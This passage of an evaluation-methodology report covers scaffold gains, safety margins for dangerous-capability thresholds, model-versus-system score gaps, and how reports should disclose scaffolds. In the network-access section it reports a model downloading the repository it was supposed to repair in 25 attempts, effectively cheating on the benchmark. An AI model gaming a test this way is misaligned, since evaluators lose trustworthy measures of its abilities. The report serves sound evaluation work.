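If the danger threshold is 50%, the model stays below it in the first two rows and exceeds it in the others. The calculation is rough. It assumes that a scaffold multiplies the odds by the same amount on every test, which is doubtful, and some of these comparisons also changed time limits or reasoning settings. Even so, it shows that no single margin fits all cases.

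These gains were all measured against a scaffold that was bare or suited the model badly. An evaluator who had tried the better scaffold before release would already have included the gain in the best-elicited score. The margin only has to cover the gains that a serious search misses, which should usually be smaller. METR's result supports this, since switching from a well-chosen general scaffold to a commercial product brought no clear gain. However, METR compared scaffolds that existed at the same time, so its result can't show how much later ones would add.

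The critical forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that an experimental scaffold produced a 427-fold speed-up in one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. An evaluator using such a result to set a margin would also need to know the speed-up with the scaffold Anthropic would otherwise have used.

The most direct evidence would come from retesting old models. An evaluator that recorded a model's best-elicited score at release could run the same version a year later in the best scaffolds then available, and measure the gain on tasks that nobody used to tune those scaffolds. The EU Code suggests this kind of evidence when it lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things a margin should reflect. AISI's trend in cyber ability can't replace it, because AISI compares successive models at a fixed token limit, whereas the margin concerns one model in successive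 scaffolds.

With enough of these measurements, an evaluator can set the margin equal to the largest past gain. If the evaluator has gains for nine earlier models and the new model is no different in kind, there is a one in ten chance that its gain will be the largest of the ten, so this margin would be enough 90% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 19 earlier models. Results from nine closely related models would provide less evidence than nine independent results, and the rule fails if scaffolds start improving faster than before.

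The margin should also grow with the time it covers. Under the Code, developers generally have to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's abilities haven't changed or a more capable replacement is due within a month. A company that controls access to its model can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a new scaffold makes it significantly more capable. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, so the margin has to cover any scaffold that appears while people might still use the model.

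The evaluator can leave a smaller margin for extra spending if the score stopped rising well before the largest budget tested, as it seems to have done for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. If the score is still rising at 100 million tokens, as on AISI's simulated networks, the margin has to cover what a user with more money or patience could get from the model.

If the margin is so large that every capable model reaches the threshold once it's added, the test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, and developers will have little reason to take it seriously. More elicitation can narrow the margin, because each serious attempt that doesn't raise the score makes a large hidden gain less likely. Harder tasks can help when scores are close to the maximum. If the best-elicited score plus a defensible margin still reaches the threshold, the developer hasn't ruled out the danger, and the cautious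 course is to apply the safeguards it would use if the score had reached the threshold without the margin.

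## Whether model and system capability are drawing apart

A safety margin allows for improvements in the scaffolds around a single model. Models also improve, and the system gap can widen or narrow with each release. If it widens, reference scores become a worse guide to what people can get out of the newest models. If it narrows, the choice of scaffold matters less.

To track the gap between model and system scores over time, an evaluator has to keep the tasks and the reference scaffold fixed, and decide which system to compare with the reference. The deployed system is the natural choice, but public records more often contain the best scaffold anyone submitted. Comparing the reference with one rather than the other can lead to different conclusions about the gap, as it does for command-line tasks.

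### Points and log-odds

Suppose an early model scores 20% in the reference scaffold and 40% in its deployed system, and a later model scores 80% and 95%.

| | Reference | System | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 20% | 40% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Later model | 80% | 95% | 15 | 1.56 |

The gap between model and system scores has narrowed in percentage points but widened in log-odds. The early system cuts the model's failures by a quarter, from 80 tasks in 100 to 60, and the later system cuts them by three quarters, from 20 to 5. The later scaffold adds fewer finished tasks (15 per 100 instead of 20), but it is more useful to someone who has to clean up after failures because it removes a larger share of them.

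Gundlach and colleagues used log-odds because a point gained near the top of the scale, such as from 94% to 95%, often reflects a larger gain in ability than a point gained in the middle. However, a single task has a large effect on the log-odds near either end of the scale. On a 100-task benchmark, going from 98 to 99 tasks solved raises the log-odds by 0.70.

The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used. Suppose a scaffold always adds 1 to a model's log-odds of success. It raises a score of 5% to 12.5%, 38% to 62%, and 90% to 96%. The gap in percentage points grows from 7.5 to 24 and then shrinks to 6, although the gap in log-odds is always 1. A gap that grows and then shrinks in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that models have come to need scaffolds less.

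### Training compute

A scaffold's gain can also be expressed as the increase in training compute that would have improved the score by the same amount. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the scaffold, and a model without the scaffold would need an estimated *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

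The paper's main example of a scaffold is LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions, tests its code and reviews failed attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so LATS improved the score by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have. But LATS could try five options at each of eight levels, with two model calls per option, so it used about 80 times as much computing per problem as a basic prompt.

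The measure is less reliable when it depends on extrapolation. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, so tenfold compute was worth about 15 points. LATS scored 39 points higher than the simpler ReAct loop, which at that rate is equivalent to about 400 times the compute (10<sup>39/15</sup>). Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain, since it rests on two models.

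By the same arithmetic, a large compute-equivalent gain may reflect weak returns to training rather than a strong scaffold. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds only 2 points on some benchmark, a scaffold that adds 10 points is equivalent to 100,000 times the compute. The measure also doesn't work when the model can't do the task at all without a scaffold, which is common in agent work.

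Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey, which also covered prompting and fine-tuning, had gains above 5. The survey left open how these gains would change as models grew. In one of its appendices, chain-of-thought prompting produced smaller gains with newer models, as expected if those models had started to reason without being asked. But the newer models were tested on different datasets, which could also explain the smaller gains.

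### Months of lead

The third measure is how many months earlier a system reaches a given score than any model does in the reference scaffold. It is easy to understand and matters to anyone who uses reference scores as early warning of new capabilities.

The lead in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the monthly rise in reference scores. A 20-point gap is a ten-month lead if reference scores rise by 2 points a month, and a two-month lead if they rise by 10. The lead can therefore shrink when models improve faster, even if the gap stays the same.

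### Splitting one release's gain

Developers often release a new model and a new scaffold together. To see what each contributed, an evaluator can run the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 55 | 72 |

The new model alone adds 15 points and the new scaffold alone adds 10. Together they add 32, so the remaining 7 come from how well they work together. If a report gives only the scores of 40 and 72, readers may credit all 32 points to the model.

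Suppose the old scaffold is also the reference. The new scaffold adds 10 points to the old model's score and 17 to the new model's, so if both models are tested with both scaffolds, the gap widens by the 7 points of fit. But if the old model's users had only the old scaffold, their gap was zero, and it has since widened by 17 points, 10 from the better scaffold and 7 from fit. The gap can therefore grow because scaffolds have improved, even if newer models depend on them no more than older ones did.

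Public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 cover a similar grid of models and scaffolds. Guo and colleagues report scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both Terminus 2, an open scaffold, and Codex CLI.

| | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% | 14.4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 8.9 | 0.37 |

Here the fit is negative, at −5.5 points, and the gap narrows on both scales. The evidence is weak because the scores come from uncontrolled public submissions, which may have used different versions of Codex CLI. The fit is also a difference between two differences, so it carries the error of all four scores. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the fit would be 6 points.

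A proper test would archive both scaffolds and run old and new models in each, with equal budgets and several attempts per task.

### What could close the gap

Absorption, in which models learn to do what a scaffold previously did for them, closes the gap between model and system scores by raising the model's reference score. Guo and colleagues describe how developers train models in interactive environments to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. A scaffold that prompts such a model to plan then adds little, because the model already plans without the prompt.

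The gap between model and system scores can shrink because the model has absorbed part of the scaffold, or because a high reference score leaves the scaffold little to add. Harder tasks help to tell the two apart. If the gap reopens on them, a ceiling was probably hiding it. Another test is to remove one part of the scaffold, such as the planner, and run the new model on tasks it often fails. If removing that part lowered an older model's score but doesn't lower the new model's, the new model has absorbed it.

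Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will make scaffolds unnecessary. They point out that as Anthropic's models improved, it redesigned the parts of Claude Code rather than removing them. This is evidence that scaffolds are still useful, but the redesigned parts may add less than they used to. Zhang and colleagues also argue, correctly, that no model upgrade can replace feedback from the environment. But even the simplest reference scaffold provides this feedback by returning the output of each command, so the argument doesn't show that elaborate scaffolds will keep their advantage over simple ones.

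The measured gap can also close even if the trained network hasn't changed. If a developer moves memory management or repeated sampling behind its own interface, an outside tester who calls "the model" also gets part of a scaffold, and the reference score rises.

### What could widen it

A developer can train a model inside the scaffold it will sell. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could benefit from training Claude in Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, and that outsiders would struggle to copy this advantage. They say their data can't show whether this is happening or how scaffolds have changed over time. They expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now, but acknowledge that future models might build the tools they need as they work.

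Joint training could widen the gap in a misleading way. For example, a model might score 70% in its own scaffold and 60% in the reference scaffold, while its successor, trained only in its own scaffold, scores 78% and 55%. The gap grows by 13 points, from 10 to 23, but users of the developer's product gain only 8. The other 5 come from the successor's lower score in the reference scaffold, which it wasn't trained in.

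Giving only the system a larger budget also widens the gap. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 used a median of 79,400 input tokens per attempt in Terminus 2 and 755,000 in the scaffold that scored 76.4%, according to Guo and colleagues. The comparison therefore combines the effects of a better scaffold and much higher token use.

Finally, developers can now automate the search for better scaffolds, which makes it quicker to fit one to each new model.

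### Repairing code

The longest comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. For SWE-bench, it plots the strongest model of the time in a simple ReAct agent against the strongest model in the best scaffold from outside developers. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, though the wording doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. For most of the period, a new model in the simple agent didn't match the previous generation's best system.

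The most recent results show signs that model and system scores are converging. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't claim to know why, but suggests benchmark saturation and the time it takes to develop scaffolds as possible causes besides a real trend. Development time could make the gap look smaller for the newest models on any such chart, because outside developers have had only weeks to tune scaffolds for them, compared with months for older models. Measuring every model's gap at the same age, say six months after release, would remove this bias.

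In the SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues compiled, scores vary less across scaffolds for the newer Claude models, but almost all of the difference comes from one result that probably belongs to an earlier model version. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%. The 33.6% result is dated 20 June 2024, four months before the release of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version that other entries used. Without it, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores range from 49.0% to 53.6%, which is hardly wider than the later range. The later range also mixes two models, since the 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the higher scores to Opus 4.5.

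A better comparison from the same survey keeps the reference scaffold fixed. The table compares scores from mini-SWE-agent with the best that Anthropic reported using its own scaffold.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's scaffold | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 0.25 |

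The gap narrows on both scales, so rising scores alone don't explain the narrowing. The lead of SWE-agent with added tools over mini-SWE-agent also shrank, from 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. The last two models belong to the same generation, so the drop from 7.5 to 5.6 reflects a stronger model rather than a later one.

The lead also seems to have shortened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with the simple mini-SWE-agent, just below the 53.6% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached in its best scaffold. With the same agent, Sonnet 4 then narrowly passed the best result for 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.5 passed the best result for Sonnet 4 by 4 points.

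This trend depends on the reasoning setting. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking but 74.4% at medium reasoning. With the lower score, its gap is 6.5 points, or 0.38 in log-odds, which is no smaller than Sonnet 4's. Anthropic's scaffold is also closed and may have changed between releases. Not all models from other developers fit the trend. Zhang and colleagues cite a score of 58.6% for Grok 4 in SWE-agent and 72–75% in a scaffold from its developer, xAI, a much larger gap than Sonnet 4's.

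### Automated scaffold search

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, write scaffolds for other models. In each round, the agent chose what to read from the code, scores and logs of every scaffold tried so far. It looked for the causes of failures and wrote new candidates, which the software then tested. A typical run tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and finished in a few hours. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

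On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 76.4% in the scaffold the search produced. Most of that 13.5-point gap existed before the search, which started from Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, a stronger human-made scaffold in which Opus 4.6 scored 74.7%. The search added 1.7 points to that score, or between one and two of the 89 tasks. The weaker Haiku 4.5 gained more over Terminus-KIRA, rising from 33.7% to 37.6%.

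Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds and tested them on the same 89 tasks, so picking the best of many candidates probably inflated both results. They defend this as standard practice on a small, expensive benchmark, and they checked the scaffolds for code that referred to specific tasks. That check can catch memorised answers, but it can't show whether a scaffold scored highest partly by chance.

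Their other experiments used separate test data. On three text-classification datasets, the automated search raised average accuracy to 48.6%, from 40.9% with the best human-made scaffold. For olympiad mathematics, it designed a way of retrieving similar solved problems, which raised the average score of five models on 200 new problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. Four of the five models had played no part in the search. A standard keyword search gave 3.4 of those 4.7 points. Automated search can find improvements that carry over to new tasks and models, but a simple tool may provide much of the gain.

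*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with a much barer scaffold that had only a shell tool. One agent attempted the Terminal-Bench tasks, another analysed the logs, and a third edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested the predictions, and the software reversed edits that hadn't worked. All three agents ran on GPT-5.4 at high effort. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours.

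Here too, the score comes from the tasks that guided the search. Lin and colleagues then got better evidence by freezing the scaffold and testing it on another benchmark and with other models. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two issues out of 500, and used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench, it helped every other model they tried.

| Model | Shell-only scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
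|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | 0.38 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models gain less from the scaffold because they can produce without it what it supplies, which would be absorption. The table doesn't clearly show this, because the weakest model gained the least and GPT-5.4 gained more than two of the other three. GPT-5.4's figure may be inflated, since the search tuned the scaffold to that model.

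The clearest result is that the scaffold helped GPT-5.4 more at high effort than at medium or extra-high effort, where it added only 2.3 points in each case. Lin and colleagues attribute this to step and time limits that suited the high setting. Some of the difference could also come from luck in choosing the best round. Even so, a developer who tunes a scaffold to one setting of one model shouldn't expect the whole gain to carry over to the next release.

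Combining improvements can also yield less than the sum of their separate gains. Used alone, the evolved memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3, and the middleware, which checks the work before the agent finishes, by 2.2. The new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3 points. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. According to Lin and colleagues, the combined parts led the model to repeat similar checks, which wasted steps on long tasks.

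The editing agent was also poor at predicting which edits would cause failures. About a third of the fixes it predicted occurred, five times the rate for random guesses, but only 12% of the failures it predicted occurred, twice the random rate. When an agent can't predict what an edit will break, it has to rerun the benchmark to find out, so each improvement requires more runs.

Neither search changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues suggest improving the scaffold and weights together as a next step, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) does this by training one model both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold, with no outside model proposing the edits. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way performed about as well as Meta-Harness on its text-classification task. If the approach works for larger agents, it could produce models that fit their own scaffolds unusually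 well.

### Command-line tasks

The best scaffolds for Terminal-Bench have kept almost the same advantage over Terminus 2 across several models. The scores come from Guo, Lee, Lin and their colleagues.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Better scaffold | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6%, Codex CLI | 14.4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4%, SageAgent | 13.7 | 0.68 |
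| Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 76.4%, Meta-Harness | 13.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.9% | 77.0%, evolved scaffold | 14.1 | 0.68 |

Newer models haven't made the best scaffolds redundant on this benchmark. The gap may be even larger for Opus 4.6, which scored 81.8% in the ForgeCode scaffold, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result from the public code.

Guo and colleagues found similar results in a wider survey of the leaderboard. Of the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, 14 had best and worst scores at least 10 points apart. These ranges tend to grow as more people submit scaffolds for a popular model, so they are a poor measure of change over time.

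The trend is different for the products people use. GPT-5 scored 15.7 points higher in Codex CLI than in the shell-based mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 scored only 2.2 points higher in Codex than in Lin and colleagues' shell-only scaffold, a difference of about two tasks. The two shell-based scaffolds aren't identical, and Lin and colleagues allowed an hour per task, but such a large drop in the gap suggests that newer OpenAI models depend less on the product.

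Anthropic's and Google's products did even worse. Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 4.9 points below its score in Terminus 2, so its deployed-system gap was negative. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Google's own Gemini CLI (59.4%) and highest in an outside scaffold (80.2%). METR also did not find a clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex. These results are hard to reconcile with a large advantage from joint training.

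The choice of reference scaffold matters here as well. With GPT-5.4, the bare shell beat Terminus 2 by 6.8 points, so using the shell as the reference cuts the evolved scaffold's advantage from 14.1 points to 7.3.

### Puzzles: a large gap and a short lead

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it on 3 February 2026.

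Land's system produces up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Some come from a text version of the grids, others from a slightly distorted picture of them or from programs the model writes. Three judges then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and each choose two answers. The most common answer is often wrong on hard puzzles, so the judges look for a good argument instead of just counting votes. On the public puzzles, using the judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote did.

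The system combines GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Preview and Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 accounts for 21 of the 29 candidates and all three judges. Land lists these results for comparison.

| Entry | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's refinement system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
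| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land describes the 54.0% in his abstract as a standalone model's score, but in his table he credits it to the company Poetiq and marks it as a refinement system. The list has no unaided score for the Gemini model in his system. The fairest baseline is the system's strongest known component, GPT-5.2, which gives a gap of 20 points, or 0.87 in log-odds, at about 20 times the cost. Failed requests and retries inflated that cost.

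Extra spending alone probably doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher. The system also did well on puzzles Land hadn't used for tuning. It scored 72.9% on the semi-private set, compared with 76.1% on the public one.

Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think ended the lead days after the announcement, scoring 84.6%. Counted from 15 December, when Land submitted his system, the lead lasted more than seven weeks. Neither figure is quite fair, because Google must also have had its version running before announcing it.

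It is also unclear whether the Deep Think preview, which overtook Land's system, is a single model or another system. It cost $77.16 per puzzle, twice as much as Land's system and about 40 times as much as GPT-5.2. That could pay for one very long chain of reasoning, or for many attempts and a way to choose between them. If Deep Think makes several attempts and picks one, it does internally what Land's candidates and judges do, and its 84.6% is a system score. The time until a single model passed 72.9% in a simple scaffold would then be a better measure of the lead.

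Land expects the gap between such a system and its best component to narrow. He notes that single-model scores on ARC-AGI-2 have sometimes nearly doubled from one release to the next. At that rate, a 20-point advantage would last about one release. His tests also suggest that some older techniques no longer help. Prescribed reasoning templates and repeated refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. But the general design may stay useful after its score is surpassed, because developers can put newer models into it. Land developed the approach with earlier models and added GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Preview only in December.

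### The answer for each kind of task

The gap between model and system scores has probably narrowed for code repair. For Anthropic's models, it narrowed in points and, less certainly, in log-odds. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, the two strongest models' scores each changed by less than 2 points between scaffolds. Because scores on both benchmarks are high, it is hard to tell whether the models now do what the scaffolds used to add or the scores simply have little room left to rise.

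On command-line tasks, whether model and system scores are drawing apart depends on the system. OpenAI's product adds less to the scores of its newer models than it did to GPT-5's, while the best specialised scaffolds still add about 14 points over Terminus 2. A company buying the standard product can therefore trust a reference score more than before, but the score still understates the most a model can do, which is what a safety tester needs to know.

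For unfamiliar puzzles and games, the gaps between model and system scores are large, but there is no consistent series of results to show a trend. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and 36 for Astra at maximum effort, but on different sets of games. These gaps may close quickly if testers add the same memory features to the reference scaffold.

For web browsing, the gap between model and system scores widened among older models. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Guo and colleagues list GPT-4 at 14.9% alone and 33.0% with its best scaffold, and GPT-4o at 13.1% alone and 54.6% with its best scaffold. GPT-4o was no better alone, so the wider gap probably reflects better scaffolds or a better fit between model and scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro's scores still differ by 20 points between scaffolds, but without a score for the model alone,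 we can't tell whether the gap has kept growing.

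## How an evaluation report should present both

Few public records contain a reference score and a deployed-system score for the same model, tasks and date, so it is hard to tell whether the two are diverging. An evaluator can provide this evidence by reporting both scores in one table and describing the scaffolds in about a page, as long as the text claims no more than the table supports.

### Write the claim first

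Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what a score should mean before deciding how to spend the testing budget, because results that rank systems reliably may rank models poorly. The best way to do this is to write the intended claim as a full sentence, with its conditions, before testing begins.

The statement "Heron 2 is better at coding than Heron 1", about an invented model and its predecessor, could be comparing two networks or two products. "Heron 2 repairs more of these 300 faults than Heron 1 when both run in the same shell-only scaffold with $2 per task" is a claim about the models, and supporting it requires the reference score. If a launch report also includes claims about what customers will get, or what the model can do at its best, it needs another column for each.

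The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. Grading should be the same throughout a comparison. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose, since testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly shows little about what it could do with a better one. For a table with three kinds of score, this means using the same tasks and grader in every column and changing only the scaffold and budget.

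### A filled-in table

All the figures below are invented. Both models ran at high reasoning effort on the same 300 code-repair tasks. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Invented example | Reference | Deployed system | Best elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | 62% (56–67) | 71% (66–76) | 81% (76–85) |
| Heron 1 | 50% (44–56) | 64% (58–69) | 69% (64–74) |
| Scaffold | PlainShell 1.4 | Heron Code 4.0 (3.1 for Heron 1) | Search scaffold, version 12 |
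| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | 5, of which a second model picks one |
| Spending limit per task | $2 | $5 | $40 |
| Average cost per task, Heron 2 | $0.80 | $1.90 | $22.00 |
| Average cost per task, Heron 1 | $0.60 | $1.50 | $17.00 |

The evaluators developed the search scaffold on 100 other tasks, so choosing the best version didn't inflate the last column. They should also publish a log of that search, so readers can see how many versions they tried to reach 81%. According to the International Network's guide, anyone who refines a test setup in stages should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

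The search scaffold, which produced the best-elicited score, solves 10 more tasks in every 100 than the product does and costs about $2,000 more, or $200 for each additional solved task. A safety tester may think this is cheap, but few customers would pay it for routine repairs.

The two deployed systems may still differ in quality even though their intervals overlap. Both attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose Heron 2 solved 50 tasks that Heron 1 missed, and Heron 1 solved 29 that Heron 2 missed. Heron 2 then leads by 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. A reader can't calculate that interval from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for every task.

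These numbers permit three sentences:

- In PlainShell 1.4, with $2 per task, Heron 2 solved 12 points more of the tasks than Heron 1 (95% interval 6 to 18).
- Customers who moved from the old product to the new one can expect to solve about 7 points more on tasks like these (1 to 13).
- With $40 and five attempts per task, Heron 2 can solve about 81% of such tasks, and a better setup might solve more.

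These results don't support the claim that Heron 2 depends less on its scaffold than Heron 1 did. The system gap fell from 14 points to 9, but each gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points in this example. The 5-point change therefore has a standard error of about 3.9 points and could easily be due to chance. The product's scaffold also changed between the two models.

The intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks and in individual runs. They don't account for the choice of PlainShell as the reference scaffold, and another scaffold might have given a different lead. For more complex data, NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. In the report's tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

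### What to disclose about the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card", a form that describes the scaffold in seven layers. The last column shows their slightly reworded entries for the "full" scaffold in their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
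| Tools | The tools, their descriptions, the format of error messages | Task-relevant tools; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, ordering, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; keyword search that returns five earlier steps |
| Scheduling | Control loop, stopping rule, retries, subagents, rollback | Three tries with growing delays; rollback of up to three checkpoints |
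| Observability | Logs, and whether others can audit failures afterwards | Full logs; last 10 checkpoints kept |
| Verification | Format checks, self-checks, tests before submission | Self-checks; full output validation; detection of anomalies such as repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, points where a person must approve | Allowlist for tools |

The layers are a good checklist, but some of these entries are too vague to be much use. "Task-relevant tools" doesn't name the tools, and "allowlist" doesn't list what the agent may do. The card also has no field for the prompt wording or the scaffold's version number, although GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench differed by about 40% between two releases of Codex CLI. The simplest remedy is to publish the scaffold's code at a fixed version and use the card to summarize it.

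Even a careful card will miss some details. In Dan and colleagues' comparison of three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command that ran for more than 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such limit. An evaluator might remember to record that difference. But Pi and OpenCode also gave the agent a different copy of Node.js from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, the grader crashed, and the attempt counted as a failure. An evaluator is unlikely to anticipate this problem when filling in a card. The observability layer therefore matters more than it seems, because someone can find the problem later if the logs are public.

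Five further details belong beside the card, because each can change a score without any change to the scaffold's code.

The report should first give the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that routing services may serve differently compressed copies of a model under the same name.

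A report should state the actual reasoning effort setting as well as its label. In Kapoor and colleagues' runs of Anthropic models, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software library they used. OpenAI doesn't publish the token limits behind its labels. Dan and colleagues call GLM-5.3's setting "max" in one table and "thinking" in another, with the same score in both, so readers have to guess that the two labels refer to the same setting.

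A report should state the number of attempts together with the rule for choosing between them. Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task in their scaffold comparison, but "one attempt" would be an incomplete description, because they reran any attempt that ran out of time or crashed without passing and counted the second result. They applied this rule to every combination and never replaced a pass, but a slow system runs out of time more often and so gets more second attempts.

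The Harness Card already lists network access under execution, but Zhang and colleagues' completed example leaves it out. Network access should have a separate line because it can invalidate a score. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 of them it downloaded the repository it was supposed to be repairing. NIST suggests standardising what agents may use in each benchmark, which would make scores easier to compare and cheating easier to spot.

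### One locked scaffold or a crossed design

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues accept either a crossed design or a "locked protocol" in which every model runs in one specified scaffold. Dan and colleagues use the same term for a protocol that locks the network and the grading but allows different models to run in different scaffolds.

A locked scaffold is enough when the claim names the scaffold, or when one model's lead is much larger than the difference a new scaffold is likely to make. It is also the only practical choice for a leaderboard with dozens of models. It isn't enough for a headline claim that ranks two models a few points apart, because a different scaffold might reverse their order.

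The smallest useful crossed design has two models, two scaffolds and one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues require the same task order, computing environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The scaffolds must also differ in a way that could plausibly matter, such as how they retrieve old material, report errors or check the work, and not just in their log format.

Heron's evaluators already have three of the four results. To get the fourth, they only need to run the old model in the new product, which would cost around $500 for 300 tasks. Suppose it scores 66%.

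| Invented example | PlainShell 1.4 | Heron Code 4.0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
| Heron 2 | 62% | 71% | 9 points |

Heron 2 leads in both scaffolds, though its 5-point lead in the product could be due to chance. With the new result, we can also divide the customers' 7-point gain between the product change and the model change. Heron 1 went from 64% to 66% when the product changed, and putting Heron 2 into the new product added the other 5 points.

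With the product's version held fixed, the gap is now 7 points smaller for Heron 2, which looks more like absorption. This still isn't conclusive, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points. With 300 tasks, the grid can only detect a difference in fit of about 8 points or more, and detecting one half that size would take four times as many tasks.

Zhang and colleagues recommend several summary statistics for such grids, including the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance and partial eta squared, which compares the interaction with the remaining error. They warn that partial eta squared is biased upwards in small grids, and that a large value is neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to swap ranks. With only four cells, a reader learns more from the scores and their intervals than from these statistics.

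Testing models in two scaffolds can show that their ranking depends on the scaffold, but a ranking that is the same in both could still change in a third. Supporting a general claim about how much scaffolds matter requires testing many more of them, chosen to represent the ones people use.

### Keeping a trend going when the scaffold changes

A report that tracks progress over time needs two series. The first shows how models have improved by scoring every new model with the same reference scaffold, tasks and budget. The second gives the score of the best system available at each date. Its scaffold and budget will keep changing, so each point needs a label that states both. If a chart switches from one series to the other partway through, gains from a better scaffold will look like improvements in the model.

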